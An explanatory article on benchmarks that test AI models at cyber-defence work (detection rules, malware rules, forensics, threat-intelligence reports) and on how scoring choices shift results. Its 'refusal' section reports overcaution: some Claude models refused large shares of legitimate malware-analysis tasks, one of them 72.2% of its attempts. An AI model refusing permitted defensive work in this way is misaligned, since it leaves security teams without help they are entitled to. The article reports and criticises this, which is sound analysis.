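Network Detection, the task with the most weight in the index, gives the model one recorded session in which an attacker exploits a flaw. The model has to write a rule for Suricata, open-source software that inspects network traffic and raises an alert when traffic matches a rule. Suppose, for example, that the crafted web request at Ardmoor went to a page called /transfer/check, and that the intruder hid a command after a semicolon in the file name field.

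A rule that simply alerts on every request to /transfer/check would catch the session given to the model. The grader then runs the rule on recordings the model was not given, some of which are variants of the same attack with a different path, different headers or a different structure. The grader awards points for each variant the rule catches, so this rule would score nothing on variants that use another path.

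GreyNoise also runs each rule on a "benign twin", a copy of the attack with the harmful part replaced by something harmless. For Ardmoor, this would be a request to the same page with an ordinary file name. The lazy rule would alert on that too and lose points. In real use, it would raise a false alarm whenever a customer sent a freight document.

The remaining recordings are unrelated traffic, some of it malicious. A rule that alerted on any web request containing a command might pass the earlier checks, but it would also alert on attacks on other products. Although a defender might want those alerts, GreyNoise deducts points for them so that a model can't score well by flagging everything that looks like an attack. A good rule for Ardmoor would look for the semicolon and command in the file-name field, whatever the path.

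Every problem also has an "oracle", a reference answer that earns full marks, which shows that a perfect score is possible. But whoever wrote the reference may have seen the other forms, so it doesn't prove that anyone could work out the answer from one session. An evaluator can check whether someone could by giving an experienced engineer only what the model receives.

GreyNoise describes the variations as the same malicious payload delivered differently. If the payload is unchanged, a rule that matches the exact command would catch many of them, but a real attacker could evade that rule by changing the command in seconds. Similar tests should therefore vary both the delivery and the command.

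The other two tasks follow the same pattern. In File Detection, the model sees one malicious file and writes a rule for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns. The rule has to recognise other builds of the same malware, so matching the file's hash won't work. In Attack Forensics, the model starts from an alert that a server is sending requests to the internet. It searches recorded data for the process responsible, the file or launcher behind that process, the attacker's address, the request used to break in and the CVE number of the flaw. For Ardmoor, the model would trace the traffic to 203.0.113.45 back to the request at 02:14. The data include failed attacks and planted harmless copies, and a model loses points for blaming one of these.

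Evaluators can build tests from their own sensors' logs without exposing a customer's staff or network. The sensors can also record an attack before anyone has written about it. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* covers 104 surges of activity against network equipment over 103 days. Sixty-eight of them came before the disclosure of a vulnerability in the same vendor's products, typically by 11 days. A problem built from such a surge would use data recorded before any public report of the flaw.

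However, the sensors mostly record attacks on internet-facing systems. No employees use the sensors, so their data can't show an intruder using a stolen password amid a company's ordinary activity. A high score on the index is much weaker evidence that a model can recognise this kind of intrusion than that it can recognise exploits and malware.

### How the weights change the ranking

The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on the three tasks. The table gives the highest score GreyNoise reported for each, as of 11 November 2026.

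| Task | Problems | Weight | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Detection | 51 | 55% | 75.9% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| File Detection | 63 | 30% | 58.4% (Grok 4.5) |
| Attack Forensics | 31 | 15% | 92.5% (Beam 1.0) |

Network Detection has the most weight because its problems are the most tested and validated, and Attack Forensics has the least because most models already do well on it. These reasons are sensible for a test designer, but they don't reflect how analysts spend their time. A team that mostly investigates alerts might want to swap the two weights.

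The weights matter because a model that does well at one task may do badly at another. Beam 1.0 scored 8.3% on Network Detection and 92.5% on Attack Forensics, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.3% and 4.6%. Under the index's weights, these two tasks contribute 18 points to Beam's overall score and 39 to GPT-5.4's. If all three tasks counted equally, they would contribute 34 and 25, putting Beam ahead before File Detection was added.

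GPT-5.4's score of 4.6% on Attack Forensics is odd, since GreyNoise calls it the least complex task. The model may have struggled with the query tool or the answer format. An evaluator who gets a result like this should read the model's attempts before concluding that it can't investigate. Still, skill also varies by task in other tests. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports that in Cisco's Sec-ACE test, one model was better at breaking into systems while others were better at investigating and repairing the damage.

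GreyNoise calls a model "capable" if it scores at least 90% of the top score, which put the threshold at 64.5%. Seven models passed, from Grok 4.5 at 71.7% down to MiniMax M3 at 64.7%. Because the label is relative, some of the seven would lose it if a much better model were tested. A capable model's rules may also not be good enough to use unchecked, since even the top-scoring model missed more than a quarter of the points.

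Cost differences among the seven models may matter more to a buyer than score differences. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the cheapest and fastest, scoring 67.9% at two cents per problem and 44 seconds per attempt. Each score averages at least three attempts per problem, which evens out some of the random variation in the answers. The scores still depend partly on chance in which 145 problems the company chose, so a gap of a point or two is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

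### What a refusal says about a model

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 74.2%, when refusals didn't count against it. Its score fell to 63.9%, just below the "capable" threshold, when each refusal was scored as zero. It answered every Network Detection problem but refused 52.4% of its attempts at File Detection, where the input is a malware file. GreyNoise puts its overall refusal rate at 16.5%. That figure is presumably weighted the way the index is, because the File Detection refusals alone would be about 23% of all attempts if every problem had the same number of attempts.

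Only models from Anthropic and Google refused any tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 72.2% of its attempts and scored 21.9% overall, while Gemini 4 Argon refused in 16.7%.

It is hard to tell from these refusals whether the models could have done the work. If the 74.2% simply excludes refused attempts, the published figures imply that Opus 5.5 earned somewhat over 60% of the points on the malware files it examined. That would be slightly better than Grok 4.5's 58.4%, the best score with refusals counted. But the comparison may favor Opus, because Grok answered everything and the files Opus refused may have been harder.

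A refusal may come from a classifier, a separate program that developers use to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wide safety margin against attempts to get around its safeguards while the company works to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. Its score on the index could therefore rise if Anthropic relaxed the screening, even with no change to the model.

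For a security team that needs a model's help, a refusal should score zero, because the team gets no help whatever the reason. The relevant refusals are those on the team's own kind of work. Opus 5.5 refused none of the attempts at writing network rules but half of the attempts at examining malware. When the aim is to measure what a model is able to do, a refusal is a missing result, and counting it as zero would understate the model's ability.

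For each task, an evaluator can publish the refusal rate, the score on the attempts the model answered, and the score with refusals counted as zero. To compare models' ability, the evaluator can also report scores on only the problems that every model answered. All of these figures should be dated, because safeguards can change from week to week.

### Attacks re-enacted for a test

An evaluator without sensors can carry out attacks on its own machines and record what happens. The evaluator then knows everything the attacker did, whereas investigators of a real incident know only what they found.

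*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, March 2026) is a Microsoft test built from recordings of re-enacted attacks, which were drawn from 37 public reports and detection references. The recordings cover Linux computers, Microsoft's Azure cloud and a system for running applications in that cloud. In each of 50 tasks, a model working as an agent searches the reports, explores up to three days of logs, runs queries and submits a detection rule. The rule counts for 65% of the score. The other 35% is for finding the relevant report (12.5%), naming the ATT&CK techniques (7.5%), looking in the right log tables (10%) and running at least two successful queries (5%).

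Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, with 0.637 out of 1, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.624. GPT-5 scored 0.572 at its best setting. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 0.337 for their rules, so Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 came entirely from the intermediate steps. Credit for steps helps a developer find where a model goes wrong. The score for the finished rule is more useful to a buyer, because a model that finds the attack with one good query is just as useful at work, even if it misses credit for intermediate steps.

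The models averaged 0.585 on the Linux tasks and 0.282 on the cloud tasks. All eight cloud tasks were in the hardest group, while many of the Linux tasks involved a single action, so the gap doesn't show that cloud logs themselves are harder for models.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran five models without the tools for reading the reports, which is close to a closed-book check. On a set of 25 tasks, Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.613 to 0.536, and the other four models' scores fell by between 0.08 and 0.15. But a model without reports automatically gets zero for finding one, which lowers Opus 4.6's score by about 0.10, more than its entire fall. The quality of its detection rules dropped by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest drop for any model was 0.07. These drops are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the reports are essential for good detection rules.

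The task descriptions probably explain this. In one, the agent must detect scheduled tasks created with the Linux command "at" by looking for shell commands piped to it. An analyst given that much detail would hardly need the report. To test whether a model can use threat intelligence, an evaluator should set a vaguer goal, such as detecting how the attacker stayed on the machine, and leave the details in the report. Outsiders can try such changes because *CTI-REALM* is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests.

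*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), another Microsoft test, covers investigation instead of rule writing. It uses eight simulated multi-stage attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used for product demonstrations. The agent has to search 57 tables of logs without a description of how the tables are organised.

The questions come from a diagram that links each security alert to the accounts, machines, files and addresses it names. A program picks two alerts, then uses the first as background for the question and something named in the second as the answer. At Ardmoor, one alert might name the intruder's program and 203.0.113.45, while another names the same program and florist.example. A question could then mention the connections to 203.0.113.45 and ask which website the intruder's program came from. The diagram contains both the answer and a route to it. An agent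 that gives the wrong final answer still gets 0.4 points for including the last finding on the route and 0.16 for the one before.

This method produced 7,542 questions, and the researchers used 589 of them as the test. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.293.

However, every answer comes from an alert, so an attack that raised no alert can't be the subject of a question. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues varied which logs GPT-4o could use. It scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.213 without the alerts and 0.459 with only the alerts. The test therefore mostly measures how well a model follows up on what other software has already detected. After the intruder at Ardmoor stopped the detection agent, that server may have raised no more alerts. An evaluator who has re-enacted an attack also knows about the steps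 that raised no alert and can write questions about them by hand.

Microsoft (2025) made the test free for anyone to use. The company can also use it to improve its own product. French, a reporter for SC Media, writes that Microsoft uses the test to evaluate Security Copilot.

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, released October 2026) grades both a model's findings and the reasoning behind them. A correct finding can still rest on bad reasoning, which matters when someone has to act on it. The team built 29 repeatable attack scenarios and recorded each in the operating system, the application and the network. The model receives a short extract from these records and must judge how far the attack had got, choosing from preparation, execution, result or "not enough evidence". It must also cite the records that support each claim.

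In the opening example, the application log contains a request to print a file of user accounts, with a code meaning the server handled the request successfully. This alone doesn't prove the command ran. An operating-system record shows that it did, and a network record shows the file's contents leaving the server. Only the three records together justify the answer "result".

The best of eight models got 44.4% of 216 extracts right, where guessing would get about 25%. The highest score for reasoning was 54.9%, and some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The extracts contained only records related to the attack, already matched across the three sources, so the models didn't have to find them. The fourth option is worth copying in other tests, because an analyst who reports a theft without enough evidence in the logs can set off an expensive response.

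### A threat analyst's ordinary work

All these tests begin after an attack has been recorded, but threat analysts also spend hours reading what others have published. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, March 2026), by Microsoft researchers, takes its tasks from a company intelligence team's daily work of sorting articles, searching for more information and drafting reports.

For the sorting task, experts decided which of 488 articles deserved attention and gave each a priority based on the type of threat and the target, with 1 the most urgent. If attackers exploit a flaw against a single company, the article gets a 1 when the flaw's severity is 9 or higher and a 2 when it is lower. An article about Ardmoor would therefore get a 1 if the flaw scored 9.8, but a 2 if the attacker needed an ordinary login, which would lower the score to 8.8.

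GPT-4o found 99% of the articles that the experts wanted, but only 36% of the articles it accepted were wanted. Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness that may add to analysts' workload. The percentages are consistent with GPT-4o accepting 98 of 99 wanted articles and 175 unwanted ones. If all 488 articles were in the test, an analyst who read only what GPT-4o accepted would read 273 and miss one wanted article. This would save time for a team that now reads everything, but not for one that already has a better filter. The models matched the experts' exact priority 55 to 60% of the time.

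In the search task, the models looked for web pages that added information to each of 55 articles. GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 useful pages per article and OpenAI's o3-mini found 3.0. A language model judged which pages were useful. According to its printed instructions, it had to check whether a page contained new facts but not whether the page was about the same incident, so an article about an unrelated attack could count. Versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that the researchers had trained further on the company's security data found fewer than 0.4 useful pages per article, so the specialised training had made them worse at searching.

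The drafting tasks ranged from copying facts to explaining them. About 82% of the indicators that GPT-4o extracted were correct. Extraction is harder than matching patterns because different kinds of identifiers can look the same. In one error, a model mistook a commit hash, which identifies a change to software code, for the hash of a malicious file. When GPT-4o labeled ATT&CK techniques, 28% of its labels were correct, and it found 23% of the techniques the experts had listed.

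GPT-4o graded each written part from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution to sources. Chen and colleagues chose these criteria because counting shared words had given misleading scores. In one trial, a thin summary scored higher than a detailed one that analysts preferred. Senior experts helped write the grading rules, then reviewed GPT-4o's grades on about 100 articles. After two rounds of changes, the grades agreed with the experts' judgments more than 95% of the time. If the researchers measured this on the same articles they had used to improve the grader, agreement on new articles would probably be lower.

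GPT-4o scored 3.5 for accuracy when explaining how an attack happened and 1.5 when describing the attacker. Its descriptions were often true but too short to use. o3-mini scored 4.6 and 3.7 on the same tasks. The scores for o3-mini and the retrained GPT-4o are within a thousandth of each other on all six criteria for describing attackers. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so one set of scores may be a copying mistake.

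The paper also describes the team's own system, which lets a model search outside databases and has experts correct its drafts. According to the text, this made the extraction of indicators 26 points more precise, but the detailed results show gains of 2 to 5 points. The gain for GPT-4o was 2.6 points, so the 26 may be a misplaced decimal point.

One expert was impressed that the system had pointed out a blank default password on many MikroTik network devices, which attackers were exploiting. The expert had read several articles on the subject and missed it. If an answer key has similar gaps, a model may lose marks for reporting something true that the experts overlooked. Evaluators should check such "errors" against the source.

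GPT-4o and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the models a team could use today. The tasks are less dated, and the set is still one of the few that cover a threat analyst's work from start to finish.

### Full-length reports and repeated questions

Many earlier studies tested models on extracts much shorter than a real report. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) list several that used extracts of 18 to 106 words and found that 83 to 89% of the extracted items were correct. They then tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, on 350 complete reports averaging 3,009 words. The models had to name the group responsible, the date its campaign began, the vulnerabilities it used and how it gained access, and 76% of the items were correct.

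A model can make more kinds of mistakes on a long report. A report about one group may mention others that used the same method, or describe the group's earlier campaigns. A model that lists everything it finds will include these too. The Ardmoor report, for instance, mentions a program from 2025 and attacks on two other companies, which a careless reader could confuse with the events of 3 September.

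The drop from the earlier figures doesn't prove that length is responsible, because those studies used different models, reports and questions. An evaluator can isolate the effect of length by asking the same model the same questions twice, once with only the relevant paragraph and once with the full report.

Mezzi and colleagues also tested whether the models answered consistently, since an analyst who asks twice and gets two different CVE numbers doesn't know which flaw to repair. They gave the models identical inputs several times, then repeatedly drew random samples from the results to see how much the average score varied. This gives a range for the average score, but two runs can have the same average and still disagree about individual reports. A team choosing a model would learn more by asking each question ten times and counting how often the answer changes.

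Finally, Mezzi and colleagues measured the models' confidence in their answers. A model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and an automated system might use these probabilities to decide which answers to accept without review. This is safe only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. If a model names the attacker in 100 reports with 90% confidence but is right about only 70 of them, the system would accept about 30 wrong attributions. The study found the models inconsistent and overconfident, and neither examples in the prompt nor further training solved the problem.

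The three models are now well behind the best, so the title's verdict is out of date. The concern about reliability is still hard to settle because few researchers measure it. Palmieri and colleagues surveyed 74 studies and found that more than twenty named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete intelligence system produced them. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

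### Why models fail at this work

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) categorized the failures of a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They had people guide the categorization because language models tend to produce justifications for their own mistakes. They attribute many of the failures to the threat intelligence, which is scattered, contradictory and quickly out of date.

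Conflicting sources were the most common problem, affecting 36% of cases for general-purpose models. In one case, several feeds described the same incident differently, and an agent alternated between attributing it to two groups, TA577 and TA551. Unfamiliar threats affected 34%. For example, the agent still recommended measures against an old program after attackers exploiting an Outlook flaw had switched to a newer one. Misleading associations affected 20%, as when the agent attributed IcedID traffic to the QakBot malware because the indicators looked alike. The percentages overlap because one case can involve several problems.

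Some of these failures may come from the scoring. Meng and colleagues scored the YARA rules that models wrote by how closely the wording matched a reference rule, and GPT-5 got 0.38 out of 1. Two rules can look quite different and catch the same files, which is why GreyNoise runs the rules. The categories are more useful than the failure rates because an evaluator can build each kind of difficulty into a test. GreyNoise's decoys already do this for misleading associations. For conflicting sources, the evaluator can supply two reports that disagree, one newer or closer to the evidence, and check which the model follows.

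### A test from Ardmoor's own logs

To test whether a model could have investigated its intrusion, Ardmoor's team might start with the logs from the week of the attack. It would have to remove everything recorded after someone noticed the intruder. Otherwise the logs would include the team's response, such as an administrator blocking 203.0.113.45, and the model could copy the team's conclusion.

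The team also needs weeks without an intrusion. A model that always reports an intrusion would get a perfect score on a test made only of intrusions, but would raise constant false alarms at work. One of the weeks without an intrusion should contain a harmless version of the strongest clue, such as a server whose detection agent stopped for a software update. The model then has to check what happened next on the server instead of treating every stopped agent as an attack.

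An analyst who didn't work on the incident should attempt the same task with the same tools and time limit. If the analyst can't find florist.example in the logs, the records may not contain enough to identify it, and the team should drop that question. The analyst's result also provides a baseline for the model's score. Finding two of the three affected machines is poor if the analyst found all three, but impressive if the analyst found only one.

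Even so, a single intrusion counts as only one case, however many questions the team writes about it, because a model might do well just by recognising that type of attack. The team can create more cases by re-enacting the intrusion on spare machines with changes that alter the investigation, such as replacing the software flaw with a stolen password or having the malware wait a week before contacting the attacker. It should run the model on each case several times, because a model that finds the intruder in one run and misses the same evidence in another still needs a person to check its work.

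## Scoring the answers

After a model answers a test's questions, software finds the answer in each response, compares it with the key and averages the results. Choices at these steps can change a score more than switching to a better model would. Berriche and colleagues measured this effect in a September 2026 audit, which also supplied many of the 2026 scores above. The audit covers ten models and eight security tests, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, and describes 15 recurring faults. CTIBench had eight of these faults and AthenaBench had six. The other six tests mostly ask multiple-choice questions about general security knowledge, and one of them, RedSage-Bench, supplies 30,000 of the 48,662 questions.

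### A score as the output of five stages

The audit treats a score as the result of five stages, each working on the output of the one before. For a model *m*, the score is

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

The formula reads from the inside out. *D* is the dataset, which contains the questions and the answer key. *P* turns each question into a prompt by adding instructions, sometimes worked examples, and the formatting that shows the model where the user's message begins. *I* is inference, in which the model writes its response. Its settings control how random the choice of words is, how long the response can be, and which characters end it. *E* extracts the answer from the response and marks it. *A* aggregates the marks into a score.

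T1685 is the key to the question about which ATT&CK technique covers stopping Ardmoor's detection agent. The prompt might require the identifier alone on the last line. If a model instead ends its response with "The technique is T1685, Disable or Modify Tools," a program that compares the whole line with the key marks the answer wrong, while one that searches the line for an identifier marks it right. RedSage-Bench's software applies three different rules to the same responses, and its documentation doesn't specify which is official. Primus-Merged, a small model trained for security work, scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

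An evaluator who keeps the raw responses can try a different extraction rule or a different way of averaging without rerunning the model. Changing the prompt or the inference settings requires new responses.

The documentation of a test seldom specifies all these choices. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight tests. The documentation left out 36 of the 72, and the published materials contradicted each other on another eight. For example, the paper on CyberMetric, a set of security knowledge questions, specifies some randomness in the model's choice of words, but the released program never turns it on. The model Primus-Merged scored 57.2% with the paper's setting and 17.2% without it.

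### Three scores that depended on the procedure

Google's Gemma-4 scored 100% or 0.2% on CTIBench's weakness-type task, depending on whether responses without a readable answer count as wrong. Each response was supposed to end with a CWE identifier alone on the last line. Gemma-4 mostly wrote fragments, such as one number repeated, and the extraction program found an identifier in only two of the 1,000 responses. Both were right. CTIBench's software divides the number of right answers by the number of readable ones, which gives 2/2, or 100%. Dividing by the number of questions gives 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

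The lower figure is the fair score for that run, because a team relying on it would have received two usable answers. It is still a poor measure of Gemma-4's ability, since the model scored 70.9% under the audit's common procedure, which changed how the software formatted the prompt and read the responses. An evaluator should therefore count unreadable answers as wrong and report how many there were. For example, if 60% of answers are readable and 90% of those are right, the score is 54%, and the reader can see that most of the loss came from formatting.

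GPT-5.4's score on SecEval, a multiple-choice test with 2,189 questions, rose from 0.3% to 81.4% when the researchers raised the limit on response length. SecEval allows five tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), which is enough for a few letters. But the Microsoft service they used to run GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16 tokens and returned an error message for every question. SecEval's software saved the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D, and the 0.3% came from the few letters that happened to match the answer key.

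Guessing a single letter at random would have scored about 14%, because 1,262 of the questions have one right answer out of four. A score far below chance probably means the software failed, and reading ten raw responses would have made this obvious.

Models that reason before they answer are especially likely to be affected by such limits. RedSage-Bench's software ends a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, puts a line break in its reasoning, so it was cut off before answering and scored zero. It scored 85.9% when the researchers let it finish.

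Attribution scores depend on whether the evaluator gives credit for related groups. In one CTIBench item, Llama 3.3 70B was given a report on a campaign that used a file named after an Indian Army recruitment drive. It answered Transparent Tribe, but the correct answer was SideCopy. The model's answer is wrong on the strict measure but earns credit on the looser one, because CTIBench's data list the two groups as related. Across the 50 reports, Llama 3.3 got 22 (44%) right on the strict measure and 35 (70%) on the looser one.

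CTIBench's software scores an answer by following links between group names, starting from the model's answer. The answer is correct if alias links alone lead to the name in the answer key, and plausible if the path also needs links between related groups. Alam and colleagues define a plausible answer as one given when the report lacks the detail to identify the group, but the software doesn't use the report in scoring. It also sets no limit on the number of links, so a group two relationships away from the right one earns the same credit as a directly related group.

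When Berriche and colleagues applied both of CTIBench's attribution scoring rules to the same answers, the largest difference was 30 points, for Qwen3.6. They give 70 points as the largest effect of scoring rules on attribution, but that figure is the gap between Llama 3.3's score under CTIBench's looser rule and its score of zero on AthenaBench, which has different questions.

### Checking the answer keys

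The audit also used the models to look for wrong answer keys. Berriche and colleagues flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. They flagged 1,140 questions, 795 of them in AthenaBench. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources such as the NVD and MITRE's catalogues. It classified the key as wrong in 238 cases, the key as right in 653, and both the key and the models' answer as wrong in 16. It couldn't reach a verdict on the remaining 91. Human reviewers checked 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46.

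Some errors in the answer keys are plain. A RedSage-Bench question asks for the length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the key is 60 instead of 52. An AthenaBench key rates a flaw as exploitable only from the machine itself and with a user's help, although the description says that remote attackers can exploit it without logging in. Other cases are closer to a dispute between experts. The key for one CTIBench item is the NVD's severity rating, and GPT-5.4 marked it wrong because CISA had rated the damage lower and the description seemed to support CISA's rating.

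The 238 errors are 23.8% of the questions checked, but the researchers checked only suspicious questions, so the rate across the whole dataset is probably different. The 238 are about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but that figure leaves out any errors among the 142 flagged questions that nobody checked. It also leaves out wrong keys that the method missed because most models agreed with the key or the models' answers were split. Estimating the overall error rate would require checking a random sample of the questions.

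### Rankings under a common procedure

When Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models under their common procedure, nine moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one test. GPT-5.4 was the exception, but only because of how they treated its failed SecEval run. The published rank changes for SecEval are consistent only if they used the corrected 81.4% as GPT-5.4's original score. If they had used the 0.3% that the released settings produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first.

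On AthenaBench, Gemma-4 rose seven places and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS fell five. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their places on both CTIBench and AthenaBench. The choice of procedure would therefore have mattered little to a buyer deciding between those two, but it could have misled a buyer comparing smaller models to run in-house.

The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how well the old and new rankings agreed. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.64 for CTIBench and 0.42 for AthenaBench. On AthenaBench, nearly all of the change in order came from the new prompts and inference settings. In a comparison that left out the attribution task, changing only how the software read the new responses barely changed the order, with a correlation of 0.99.

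Tasks that sound alike can also rank the models differently. The rankings from the severity tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench agree only weakly, at 0.29 on a similar scale. Berriche and colleagues attribute this largely to incompatible scoring, partly because CTIBench reports an average error, where lower is better, while AthenaBench reports a percentage, where higher is better. But AthenaBench calculates its percentage from the same average error, so the two measures give the same ranking once the difference in direction is accounted for. The different questions and the treatment of unreadable answers are more likely causes. With only ten models, chance may also play a part.

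### Whether the tasks measure different abilities

A test with more tasks doesn't necessarily measure more abilities. To check this, Berriche and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns behind the variation in a table of numbers. In their table of ten models' scores on 23 tasks, one component explained 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so more tasks add little information.

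The calculation as described may not support that conclusion. The table has a row for each task and a column for each model, and the columns were standardised, which removes each model's average score. Suppose model A scores 90%, 70% and 40% on three tasks, and model B scores 80%, 60% and 30%. Once standardised, the two columns are identical, and one component explains all the variance. This would show that both models score lower on the same tasks, which could be true even if the tasks measured different abilities.

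A better check would standardise each task's scores across the models, leaving only how the models compare on each task. The conclusion might still hold, since strong models tend to do well on many tasks. There are exceptions outside the audit, such as Beam 1.0, which did very well on one of GreyNoise's tasks and very badly on another. Until someone does this calculation, evaluators should publish a score for each task as well as any combined score.

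### Marking severity ratings

The same CVSS answer can score from zero to nearly 90%, depending on the scoring rule. Analysts write the eight judgements as a line of abbreviations called a vector. The vector for the Ardmoor flaw contains AV:N (attack over a network), AC:L (low complexity), PR:N (no privileges required), UI:N (no user action), S:U (damage that doesn't spread), and C:H, I:H and A:H (high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability).

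If the attacker needed an ordinary user's login, PR:N would become PR:L (low privileges). For a flaw whose damage doesn't spread, version 3.1 of the standard adds two terms and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

High damage counts as 0.56 for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Requiring a login lowers the value for privileges from 0.85 to 0.62 and the exploitability to 2.84. The sum is then 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

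Suppose the key is the first vector and a model gives the second. The table shows how five rules would mark it.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| All eight judgements must match | Wrong |
| Share of judgements that match | 7 of 8, or 87.5% |
| CTIBench's error | 1.0 point |
| AthenaBench's percentage | 1 − 1.0/7.7, or 87% |
| Severity band must match | Wrong, "high" instead of "critical" |

The last rule suits a team that sets repair deadlines by severity band, but a developer who wants to know what a model misreads needs its accuracy on each of the eight judgements. Alam and colleagues calculated this for CTIBench and found that the models of 2024 were fairly good at judging whether an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, but struggled with the privileges required and with damage to confidentiality and integrity. The researchers suggest that the descriptions often lack the necessary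 detail.

Unreadable answers are a problem here too. AthenaBench's software leaves them out of the average. Berriche and colleagues counted each one as an error of ten points, a harsh penalty that lowered the scores of nine models and cut Gemma-4's from 85.4% to zero. Suppose a model's readable answers are off by one point on average, but 30% of its answers are unreadable. Leaving out the unreadable answers gives a score of 87%. Counting them as ten points off raises the average error to 3.7 and gives 52%, while giving each one a mark of zero gives 61%. The last option is the easiest to explain, because unreadable answers are then penalized the same way as in any other task.

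### Marking lists of answers

When the answer key is a list, as for ATT&CK techniques or mitigations, most evaluators use F1. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are right, and *r* is the share of the right answers that it found, then F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). A model can't score well by listing every technique it can produce, which makes *p* low, or by giving only its most likely answer, which makes *r* low.

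How an evaluator averages F1 over many questions also affects the score. Suppose one description has nine techniques and the model finds exactly those nine, while another has one technique and the model gives a wrong one. Averaging the two F1 scores, 1 and 0, gives 0.5. Pooling all the answers first gives nine right out of ten given and ten expected, for an F1 of 0.9. Pooling favours models that do well on long lists. Alam and colleagues write in the CTIBench paper that they pooled the answers (micro-F1), but they label the results as an average of separate scores (macro-F1). A later team can't compare its score with theirs without knowing which is right.

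Deason and colleagues also report the Jaccard score for CyberSOCEval's multiple-choice questions. It is the number of options in both the model's answer and the key, divided by the number in either. If the right options are A and C and the model selects A, C and D, the Jaccard score is 2/3, while strict marking gives zero. Partial credit shows how close a model came, but it also rewards guessing.

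### What guessing would score

A score of 20% on AthenaBench's knowledge questions is no better than chance, because each question has five options and one right answer. The same score on CyberSOCEval would be well above chance. Its questions have six options, one or more of which can be correct, so there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible answers, and a random guess would be right about 1.6% of the time.

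The chance level also depends on how someone guesses. Deason and colleagues calculate 1.7% for a guesser who first picks at random how many options to select, and 2.9% for one who always selects two, the most common number of right answers. Always selecting one option would do better. By their count, 201 of the 588 questions have one right answer, so this would score 201/588 × 1/6, or 5.7%, if every question had six options. Under the Jaccard score, selecting all six options every time would score about 32%, so a partial-credit score of 40% would be only about eight points better than that strategy.

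An evaluator can put scores from different formats on a common scale with the formula (score − chance)/(1 − chance), where chance is the score expected from blind guessing. A score of 60% then becomes 50% on questions with one right answer among five options, and 59% on CyberSOCEval's format, where the chance level is one in 63. The formula corrects only for blind guessing, so a model that can rule out two implausible options will still get an inflated score.

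Predicting severity scores has a chance level too, even though it isn't multiple choice. Suppose a third of the flaws in a test score 9.8, a third 7.5 and a third 5.4. A program that answered 7.5 every time would be off by 1.47 points on average and score 81% under AthenaBench's formula. The real mix of severities will differ, so an evaluator should calculate the best constant answer's score on the actual dataset and publish it beside the models' results.

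### Sampling error

The questions in a test are a sample of the questions an evaluator could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table gives this margin for a score of 60%.

| Questions | A task of this size | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | CTIBench: attribution | 13.6 points |
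| 100 | AthenaBench: attribution | 9.6 points |
| 588 | CyberSOCEval: threat intelligence | 4.0 points |
| 2,000 | AthenaBench: weakness type | 2.1 points |

With 50 questions, a score of 60% is consistent with a true ability from about 46% to 74%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many questions, so a small test by an in-house team can identify a poor model but will rarely distinguish between two good ones.

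The formula works badly for scores near zero or 100%. GPT-5.4 listed exactly the right techniques for three of CTIBench's 60 descriptions, or 5%. The formula gives a margin of error of 5.5 points, which would allow a score below zero. The Wilson interval, which Berriche and colleagues use for some of their percentages, gives a range of about 2% to 14%.

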